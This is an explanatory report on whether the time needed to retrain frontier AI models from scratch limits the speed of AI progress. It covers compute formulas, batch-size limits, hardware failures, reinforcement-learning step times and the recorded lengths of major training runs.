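# Training compute as a limit on how fast AI models can be retrained

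## What retraining is and why it might limit the pace of AI progress

Retraining an AI model means training a new one from the beginning instead of adjusting an existing one. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the field by more than 100 independent experts. AI systems are doing a growing share of the research and programming behind new models. But if each generation still needs a training run of several months, the length of that run could limit how quickly new generations appear, however fast the research goes.

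The timing of training runs has also become a matter of policy. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. The company will also test a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

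### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a model starts well before its final training run, the one that produces the released version. Developers collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and settle on a design. They also run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute (computing power) for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to final training runs. Final runs' share of this spending was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The sample is small and the figures measure money rather than calculations, but they suggest that a faster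 final run would leave most of a developer's research computing unchanged.

Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer sets to random values. The network receives a fragment of text and predicts what follows. An algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats with new material, over billions or trillions of examples. Many chips can share the work of one step, but the steps must run in sequence because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. All later training builds on the result, a base model (or core model) that predicts a broad range of text and other data.

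Retraining might limit the pace of AI progress because developers choose a network's design and much of the training method at the start of pretraining. If researchers find a better design partway through, the partly trained weights usually won't fit it, so the developer has to wait for another run to use the new design.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Developers train the base model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a piece of code works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this stage as moderately demanding in compute. It also notes that gains in capability used to come mostly from larger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting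 models compute for longer when they answer.

Developers alternate post-training with testing until the model meets their requirements, and a trained model can fail at this stage. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A model can be released to the public or only inside the company. The internal release date is the one that matters for the pace of research, because the new model can help build its successor from then on.

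Companies keep updating a model after release by fine-tuning it further and connecting it to databases of recent facts, without repeating pretraining. Several named models can therefore share one base model, and the gap between two product launches can be much shorter than the retraining cycle. The retraining cycle is the calendar time from one base model to the next, including preparation, the training run and testing. Run length is only the time from the start to the end of the final training run.

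### Counting compute and software progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with decimals. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two FLOP. It estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so one H100 running continuously at that speed would take about 16,000 years to do the same number of operations.

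Since developers use many kinds of chips, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The world's stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated in November 2026).

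Compute is only part of what makes a model good. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, defines software progress in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Some writers use the term more broadly. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who writes about the speed of AI progress, also counted better prompts and the software tools around a model. Those improvements need no new training run, so retraining looks like a less serious bottleneck under the broader definition.

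Effective compute combines hardware and software progress in one number by multiplying the FLOP of a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some earlier date. If this year's methods need a quarter of the FLOP that last year's needed for the same result, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in last year's terms. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, with a range from two to six. Together, these central estimates imply that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses about tenfold, which is the result of combining fivefold compute growth with the low end of Epoch AI's range for algorithms.

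### Better models and larger models

How soon a developer can train a better model with the same compute is easily confused with how soon it can train a larger model, meaning one that takes more FLOP.

Training a larger model takes more chips, faster chips or a longer run. Longer runs lengthen the retraining cycle, and *Longest training run* estimates that run length has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Adding chips requires factories, power and construction. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and better programming cannot cut that to a month.

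A better model on the same compute needs none of this. It needs software progress and enough time on chips that the developer already has. The developer can also choose how to use a gain in efficiency, and Davidson describes the choice in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Normally a developer keeps the FLOP constant or raises it, and gets a smarter model. It could instead cut the FLOP and train an equally smart model in less time. For a run that used to take 100 days, a fourfold gain in efficiency offers these options, among others:

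| Use of the fourfold gain | FLOP, compared with the old run | Run length on the same chips | Effective compute, compared with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for capability | the same | 100 days | 4 times |
| Split between the two | half | 50 days | 2 times |
| All for speed | a quarter | 25 days | the same |

The shorter runs depend on the work still dividing well across all the chips. Davidson states the same condition and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if it isn't met.

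AI models can improve without getting larger, so progress does not depend entirely on building data centres, but training on existing chips still takes time. A fixed set of chips provides a fixed number of FLOP per day. If a developer wants a new model every 10 days instead of every 100, each model can use on average only a tenth of the FLOP. This holds whether the developer trains the models one after another or several at once on separate parts of the cluster.

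### The bottleneck argument

The length of the cycle matters most to people who expect AI progress to become very fast. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software and progress accelerates, even though the number and quality of chips stay the same. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software efficiency could grow by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI takes over AI research, before progress runs into limits. At the recent rate of tenfold growth a year, that much progress would take 6 to 16 years.

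Suppose AI researchers delivered the lower figure, a millionfold gain, within one year. With a new generation every three months, each would need about 30 times the effective compute of the one before. If generations came every two weeks, a factor of 1.7 would be enough. Long cycles therefore require much larger jumps between successive models, and a weaker model would have to prepare each jump. Forecasts of progress within a few months allow time for very few cycles unless the cycles become short.

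In his 2023 talk, Davidson described the objection that developers must retrain from scratch to use new algorithmic ideas, which takes many months, so large gains within a few months are out of reach. He expected retraining to slow progress a lot under current methods but did not find the objection decisive. He returned to it in the March 2025 Forethought note, which models AI progress as a loop of improving the software and then retraining the AI. He tentatively concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

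Set out in full, the argument for a bottleneck has four premises:

1. A much better model needs a new training run from scratch.
2. Such a run takes months.
3. Neither the supply of chips nor the efficiency of training can improve fast enough to cut the run to weeks.
4. Research gains that developers have not yet trained into a model cannot speed up further research.

The conclusion is that model generations cannot follow one another within weeks.

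How much a developer needs to train from scratch depends on what counts as a "much better" model and on how far an old base model can be improved. Davidson observed in 2023 that fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the initial training compute, and tools and prompts often require no retraining. Someone who thinks retraining limits progress could accept this but argue that these methods only draw out abilities the base model already has. They could argue that the gains eventually run out, and that the next large improvement requires new pretraining.

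The premise that a training run takes months is the easiest to measure. Davidson's 2025 note assumes about three months for a leading model. But developers choose the length of today's runs based on today's pace of progress. A company that now accepts a 100-day run to get the best possible model might prefer 20 days if its methods were improving every week.

To cut a 100-day run to 10 days at the same effective compute, a developer needs ten times the computing power, ten times the training efficiency, or a mix of the two. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. If AI researchers made that progress ten times faster, which Davidson considered a real possibility in 2023, it would take about two and a half months. The developer would also have to use the whole gain to shorten the run rather than to make the model more capable. The retraining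 bottleneck could also keep software progress from ever becoming that fast, so the premise about shorter runs partly depends on the one about untrained research gains.

That last premise concerns the weeks during a training run. Human and AI researchers keep finding better methods in that time, but the AI systems doing the research stay as capable as their last training made them. Some discoveries still help at once. If a new technique halves the compute that an existing model needs to operate, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips and so has twice as much research labour. A believer in the bottleneck would reply that running more copies does not make any of them more capable, and that experiments also use compute. This reply is compatible with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that carrying out research tasks now takes almost no human time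 but still takes compute, and lists chip fabrication, the electricity grid and the connections between chips among the possible limits on progress.

If the first three premises are true, generations of much better models will stay months apart. Research could still accelerate between generations through more copies of the models, more efficient experiments and better tools. Only the fourth premise rules that out, so someone who rejects it can accept that new base models arrive slowly and still expect very fast progress in AI.

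## How compute, chips and time determine the length of a training run

Four quantities set the length of a training run: the total FLOP it needs, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed that training actually uses. They combine in a short formula:

run length = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

The size of the model and the amount of training text determine the total FLOP. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per weight per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Two of these are for making the prediction and four are for working out how to correct the weight. Peak speed depends on the chip and on how precisely it stores each number. Denain and Wu give the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit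 numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to judge from outside a company. A chip often runs below its peak speed because it is waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. Their figures for reinforcement learning are lower, at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, because much of that work is generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently.

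### A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at 35% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and 100,000 of them do 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so the run would take about 14 million seconds, or 165 days. It would take 11 days on the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, roughly the size of Colossus 2. The table also includes a site that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI puts at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, as well as a lower utilisation and a larger run.

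| H100-equivalents | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 15% | 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 days | 386 days | 331 days |
| 700,000 (New Carlisle) | 24 days | 55 days | 47 days |
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 11 days | 26 days | 22 days |

The formula gives about 400 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, however many chips the developer uses. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which makes the rent $600 million to $1.2 billion. Prices have since risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transactions averaged $2.74 by mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those rates the rent would be about $1.1 billion and $1.4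 billion respectively. In theory a short run costs no more than a long one, but the developer needs fifteen times as many chips at once.

Grok 4's training run is probably no longer the largest. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, but notes that such figures are estimates because the companies do not publish the details. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and says these probably include Anthropic's Mythos 5.

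Astra's training run provides a rough check of the formula. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that it took 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, but doesn't explain where the duration comes from. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, the chips were Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwells, each of which does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit FLOP per second as an H100. At full speed, they would take 42 to 46 days to perform 9 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The reported duration therefore implies a utilisation of 35% to 51%, at or above the top of Denain and Wu's range. That is plausible for newer hardware and software, or if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, but an error in the compute estimate or the reported duration would shift it considerably.

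*MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report that Microsoft AI published in June 2026, gives more detail about a smaller run, which pretrained a model on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. It has about a trillion weights, but only 35 billion are used for any one token. The rule of thumb gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the chips could do in under four days at peak speed. The run lost 51 hours to interruptions and slowdowns, a tenth of its total length, so it must have lasted about three weeks. That puts utilisation at about 17%, or somewhat more, since the rule of thumb leaves out some of the arithmetic.

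### Batch size and sequential steps

Under the formula, doubling the number of chips halves the training time. This holds only if the extra chips can do useful work at the same time as the others.

In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, compute how the model should change based on each one, and average the results into one correction, called the gradient. The result from any single example is noisy. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, so the developer can safely make a bigger adjustment and needs fewer steps. But once the batch is large enough to give nearly the right direction, doubling it barely improves the gradient, and the work of the additional chips is mostly redundant.

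McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. (Amodei was then at OpenAI.) Let B be the batch size, S the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E the number of examples processed on the way. S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, with an enormous batch, and E_min the smallest possible number of examples, with a tiny one. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. Then:

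S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

The number of steps measures how long training must take in sequence, and the number of examples measures how much compute it uses. Changing the batch size B reduces one and increases the other.

| Batch size, as a multiple of B_crit | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Examples, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
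| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Well below the critical batch size, doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps and adds little compute. At the critical size, doubling the batch cuts the steps by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 times the minimum, and raises the compute by half. Suppose the 165-day run on 100,000 chips used exactly the critical batch size. With 200,000 chips and a doubled batch, each step would take as long as before, and the run would last 124 days rather than the 83 it would take if the steps halved. Even an unlimited number of chips could not shorten the run below 83 days if they were used only to enlarge the batch.

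McCandlish and colleagues tested the relation by training models at many batch sizes, tuning the size of the adjustments for each one, on tasks from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The curve fitted the results well on most tasks. The critical size ranged from about 20 examples for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for Dota, and it typically grew by a factor of ten or more during a single run. Their language model was a small network of a type that developers have since abandoned. The researchers also proposed a way to estimate the critical size from the noise in the gradients, without a series of full runs.

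Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) later measured the critical batch size on language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. Their paper, *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that it depends mostly on the amount of training data. Doubling the size of the model on the same data raised it by only about 6%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result for data as a formula, in which the critical batch size in tokens is about 22.91 × N^0.47, where N is the total number of training tokens. With 100 times the data, the critical batch size is nearly 9 times as large, but a run at that size still needs more than 11 times as many steps.

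For a run of 30 trillion tokens, like Microsoft's, the law gives a critical batch of about 50 million tokens and roughly 600,000 steps. This is a long extrapolation, to about 200 times the largest number of tokens for which the 2025 paper used the law. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give reason to doubt it. They continued training from saved copies of two partly trained models, of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did no harm. The critical size rose quickly early in training and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. If it stayed there, 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 million steps. They also found that the shortcut of McCandlish and colleagues underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude, so a developer cannot rely on it to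 plan a large run.

If the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run needs 600,000 steps, each step can take 24 seconds in a 165-day run but only 1.6 seconds in an 11-day run. If it needs 1.8 million steps, the 11-day run allows only half a second per step. But the threshold is not a hard limit on batch size. Zhang and colleagues place it where a run needs 20% more data than it would under perfect scaling, which is about a fifth of B_crit as McCandlish and colleagues define it. By the same formula, a developer could use a batch five times larger and cut the 600,000 steps to 200,000, but the run would need two-thirds more compute. At these sizes, the need for sequential steps increases the compute required for a very short run, but it does not by itself force a run to last months.

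### Communication and memory

A step of one or two seconds is difficult for a different reason. If 1.5 million H100s share a batch of 50 million tokens, each chip gets 33 tokens, so a single document of 4,096 tokens occupies more than 120 chips. These chips have to divide the layers of the network, or the calculations within one layer, and exchange intermediate results before any of them can finish. At the end of the step, all the groups of chips must combine their gradients. Adding chips without enlarging the batch gives each chip less arithmetic to do, but much of the communication remains.

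In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI report that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model slowed training in early tests, even though the useful FLOP per token stayed nearly unchanged. Training slowed because every additional expert takes up memory, and the chips must synchronise and update its weights even though most tokens never use it. Some obvious remedies failed. For example, running communication and arithmetic at the same time could slow the arithmetic by more than the overlap saved.

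The rebuilt software reached 858 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip on a model with 1.2 trillion weights. That is about a third of the Nvidia B300's peak for 16-bit numbers, and a smaller share of its peak for the 8-bit numbers used for part of the work. The test ran on 512 chips, so the result doesn't reflect the problems that appear with 100,000.

Limited memory can also slow training. A chip has to keep the intermediate results of the forward calculation until it calculates the corrections. If they don't fit, it can discard them and calculate them again later. Tao and colleagues found that recomputing every block of the network removed nearly two-thirds of this stored data and reduced peak memory by about a quarter, but slowed training by about a fifth. The chips stay busy during recomputation, but the extra arithmetic does not count towards the useful FLOP in the formula.

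Developers therefore cannot simply choose the design that needs the fewest FLOP. Microsoft AI compared its chosen layout, which alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones, with two designs that use experts in every layer. The alternatives were about as efficient in FLOP, since the chosen layout would have needed 94% and 103% of its compute to match them. But it would have needed only 73% and 82% of its training time. A comparison in FLOP alone would have favored the second alternative, even though it was slower to train.

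Splitting a run between sites makes communication harder still. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, which is short compared with a training step of one or two seconds. The volume of data is the larger problem. The gradients of a model with a trillion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, come to 2 terabytes, and a link of one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send them once. A developer could build much faster links, compress the gradients or let the sites train separately for several steps between exchanges, at some risk to the quality of training. Microsoft kept its main run at one site, on one type of chip, to reduce such problems. The number to use in the formula is therefore usually the size of the largest connected cluster, not the total number of chips a company owns.

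### Hardware failures

If one chip or network connection fails during a synchronised run, the other chips usually have to stop, reload the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the work done since then. Microsoft AI lists node failures, broken network links, exhausted memory and stalled saves among the causes of interruptions in its training, and treats a slowdown as a production incident even when the run continues. It measures lost time by goodput, the ratio of a run's ideal duration to its actual duration, which was 90% for its three-week run. Of the 51 hours lost, the run spent 14 making no training steps and 6.5 repeating earlier work. It lost another 18 because the chips ran below their normal speed, mainly while saving the weights or when the network, memory or hardware deteriorated.

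Adding chips does little to reduce the calendar time lost to breakdowns. Fifteen times as many chips fail about fifteen times as often, but the run lasts a fifteenth as long, so the expected number of failures stays the same. If each failure stops the whole cluster for the same length of time, the total delay also stays the same.

Microsoft's run lost about 20 hours to stoppages and repeated work over roughly 4 million chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 400 million chip-hours would lose about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, no matter how many chips it used. With that loss added, the 11-day run on 1.5 million H100s would take more than three months.

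That is almost certainly too pessimistic. Some of Microsoft's delays, such as the time it takes to start a run, don't grow with the run's size, and bigger developers have stronger reasons to invest in fast recovery. If OpenAI had lost time at the same rate, its chips would have stood idle or repeated work for about half of the Astra run, and would have had to run at 70% to 100% of peak speed for the rest. So if the published estimates for Astra are roughly right, OpenAI recovered from failures much faster. Still, to finish a frontier run in 11 days, a developer needs to shorten each stoppage to minutes or less, or keep the rest of the cluster working while it replaces the broken part.

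### Why reinforcement learning runs step by step

Pretraining uses text that exists before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its training data during the run by attempting problems, which the developer scores. After each update of the weights, the next attempts should come from the updated model, because the old ones show what an earlier version would have done.

More chips cannot easily shorten the time each attempt takes, because a model writes its answer one token after another. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Suppose the longest attempts have 50,000 tokens and the model generates 100 tokens per second. Each step then takes more than eight minutes, and 5,000 steps take 29 days, not counting scoring and updating. The number of steps is realistic, since Microsoft AI describes reinforcement learning runs of thousands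 of steps for its model, but the answer length and generation speed are only illustrative. A model learning to write software also has to wait for programs and tests to run.

More chips let the developer run more attempts side by side, but they don't reduce the minimum time per step. McCandlish and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to have a large critical batch size, especially when rewards are rare or come only after many actions, and the Dota results were consistent with this. A big cluster can therefore make good use of thousands of simultaneous attempts per step.

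Developers can reduce that time by using chips that generate text faster, limiting the length of answers, or letting a slightly outdated version of the model write the next attempts while the update is still running. This overlap keeps the chips busy for a larger share of the time, but the training material no longer comes from the current model. Developers can also split the training among specialist models. Microsoft trained one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in a single model. Specialists can train at the same time, although combining them adds a stage.

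The formula is least accurate for reinforcement learning. If the chips spend much of their time waiting for the slowest answers, total FLOP and cluster size are poor predictors of how long the run takes. A cluster that cuts pretraining to 11 days could leave post-training almost as long as before.

### Methods that shorten a run

Some recent methods shorten a run without more chips or a smaller model, and others make it easier to use additional chips. Merrill and colleagues developed a method of the second kind. They found that the critical batch size starts near zero and then grows, so they began with a small batch and doubled it twice during training. Their model of 1 billion weights reached a slightly better result than the original run in 43% fewer steps. The number of tokens did not change, so this saves calendar time only if the developer has enough chips to process the larger batches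 as quickly as the small ones.

Token superposition gave a larger gain. *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (May 2026), from the AI company Nous Research, describes a change to the first 20% to 40% of pretraining. The software groups neighbouring tokens into bags of, for example, 8 or 16 and averages the numbers that represent them. The model then learns to predict which tokens appear in the next bag, in any order, instead of predicting the next token. This lets it cover 8 or 16 times as much text with the same amount of computation. The rest of the run uses normal training, because a model trained only on bags cannot write usable text. The finished model has the same structure as a normally trained one and costs the same to run.

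Nous Research tested superposition on four models, the largest a mixture of experts with 10 billion weights, about 1 billion of which are used for each token. Training that model took 12,311 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s without superposition and 4,768 with it, a reduction of more than 60%. The run with superposition also ended with a slightly lower error and better scores on all four benchmarks. A model with 3 billion weights trained about 1.8 times as fast with superposition. Both versions used the same FLOP per step, but the one with superposition needed fewer steps to reach the same quality. The method therefore reduces the total FLOP in the formula and leaves the speed of the chips unchanged.

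If a gain of that size carried over to the frontier, the 165-day run would take about 64 days, but there are reasons to expect a smaller one. The largest test used the equivalent of about 30,000 H100-hours, some 13,000 times less than the example run, and Nous Research tried only one configuration at that size. The best bag size grew with the model, but Nous Research says it has too few data points to predict the right setting for a frontier model without a proper scaling study. It also did not test how the method affects the model's handling of long documents.

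The method also uses more text. The 10-billion-weight model was trained on 2 trillion tokens with superposition and 1.05 trillion without it. At that ratio, Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens would become about 57 trillion. When Nous Research trained both versions on the same number of tokens, the one with superposition performed worse. The method would help a developer short of chips, but it might hurt one that has already used most of the good text available to it.

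Microsoft AI warns that the benefits of new designs and data often shrink as the compute budget grows. It therefore tests each proposed change by training models of several sizes, from 365 million to more than 35 billion active weights, and compares the results across all sizes with those of the existing design before adopting the change. Token superposition has been shown to work only at the lower end of such a range, so a developer that wanted to use it to shorten a frontier run would first have to spend time and compute testing it at the larger sizes.

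## How long frontier training runs take and how often new base models appear

Much of what outsiders know about run lengths comes from two analyses by Epoch AI. The first covers the 38 language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out and whose training time Epoch AI could estimate. Their run length grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The second covers notable AI models of every kind since 2010, except those fine-tuned from an existing base model. Their run length grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year.

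The two figures differ mostly because the wider list includes image classifiers, speech recognisers, game-playing programs and weather models, many of which trained for hours or days. AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto, took 5.5 days in 2012, and FGN, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2025, took 3 days. Developers of such models have had little reason to train them for longer each year. A few trained for months, including OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and trained for 296 days in 2019. No language model on the list from before 2020 trained for more than 30 days, but several since 2022 have taken three months or more.

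Neither analysis reaches 2026, and developers now publish few run lengths. The wider list gives run lengths for 28 models from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 3 from 2025, the latest from July. Delays in collecting the data may explain part of the drop, but the largest developers do keep such details private. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture.

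### The record-setting runs from 2020 to 2025

The growth rate also changed around 2023, which a single figure does not show. Each model below had the most training compute of any in the wider list when it came out.

| Model and developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 days | 2.7 × 10²² |
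| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days | 3.9 × 10²² |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

Training runs became more than six times longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then stopped getting longer. Three other large models from 2024 took a similar time to train: Llama 3.1-405B took 89 days, Nemotron-4 340B took 92 and Mistral Large took 104. Davidson's assumption that a leading model takes about three months to train therefore fits 2023 to early 2025 well. All of Grok 3's extra compute over GPT-4 came from more and faster chips, which did nearly 18 times as many FLOP per day.

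If frontier runs have stayed at the three-month plateau, the trend of run length growing 1.4-fold a year now overstates how long they take. Epoch AI's central estimate is that extending runs beyond 8.6 months stops being worthwhile, and it expects the trend to reach that length in May 2027. At 1.4-fold growth a year, that implies a run of about seven months in September 2026.

The table also suggests that developers largely chose to train for three months. At Grok 3's daily rate of compute, GPT-4's training would have taken five or six days, provided the work divided equally well across the larger cluster. xAI instead trained for 90 days and used about 17 times as much compute. Much longer runs tend to come from developers with few chips. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi took 180 days to train Falcon-180B with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while ByteDance finished a production run of almost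 the same size in 21 days. In 2025, LG spent 133 days on EXAONE 4.0, which used less than 1% of Grok 3's compute.

Some of these durations are better supported than others. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded from leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. The 95 days in Epoch AI's list is the midpoint of that range, so it probably comes from the same leak. Brockman has since confirmed to Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 "or so", and OpenAI released it in March 2023. The run therefore took about a third of the ten months between the start of training and the release.

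### OpenAI's base models in 2026

Public evidence gives approximate dates for new base models in 2026 but almost no information about how long their training runs took. On 12 March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure conference that the company was training "right now" at its first site in Abilene, Texas, and that he hoped the result would be the best model in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about OpenAI's models, includes the quotation and a guess that he meant GPT-6.

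He more likely meant a model codenamed Spud. Later that month, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* described a leaked memo in which Altman told employees that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud and would have a strong model in "a few weeks". Brockman has confirmed on the record that Spud was a new base model, calling it "a new pre-train" in Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and the timing makes it very likely that GPT-5.5 is Spud.

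If so, about a month passed between the end of pretraining and the release, compared with about seven for GPT-4. The work before the run took far longer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, Brockman describes GPT-5.5 as the culmination of a two-year research effort. A developer that releases base models a few months apart must therefore be preparing several at once, and the gap between releases can be much shorter than the time each model took to develop.

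GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI said it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pretrain, and he didn't answer that part of the question. Circumstantial evidence suggests it was. A record-sized run is hard to explain as further training of Spud alone, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge as extending to April 2026, after Spud's pretraining had reportedly ended. But OpenAI could have added recent facts in later training, so the April date is not conclusive.

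The only published duration for Astra's training run, 90 to 120 days in Infobae, is probably an assumption made to estimate the run's cost. Infobae uses a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. For 100,000 chips, 90 days at the lower price comes to $540 million and 120 days at the higher price to about $1 billion, which nearly matches Infobae's cost range of $500 million to $1 billion. If so, the 35% to 51% utilisation calculated from that duration is not a real check on the formula for run length.

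According to another leak, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra, a model family*, Astra models were already in testing by about the start of August. If OpenAI collected all the pretraining text before the run began, pretraining started in April at the earliest. That leaves at most about four months for pretraining and any post-training before the tests, well short of the seven months implied by the old trend. If OpenAI added newer text partway through, the run could have started earlier and lasted longer.

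Another estimate fits a run of about three months. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in October 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips for about three months. Astra's reported compute is close to 10²⁷ FLOP, and its 100,000 newer chips have the peak speed of about 250,000 H100s. The estimate for Astra still depends on guesses about compute and utilisation, and OpenAI has confirmed only the number of chips.

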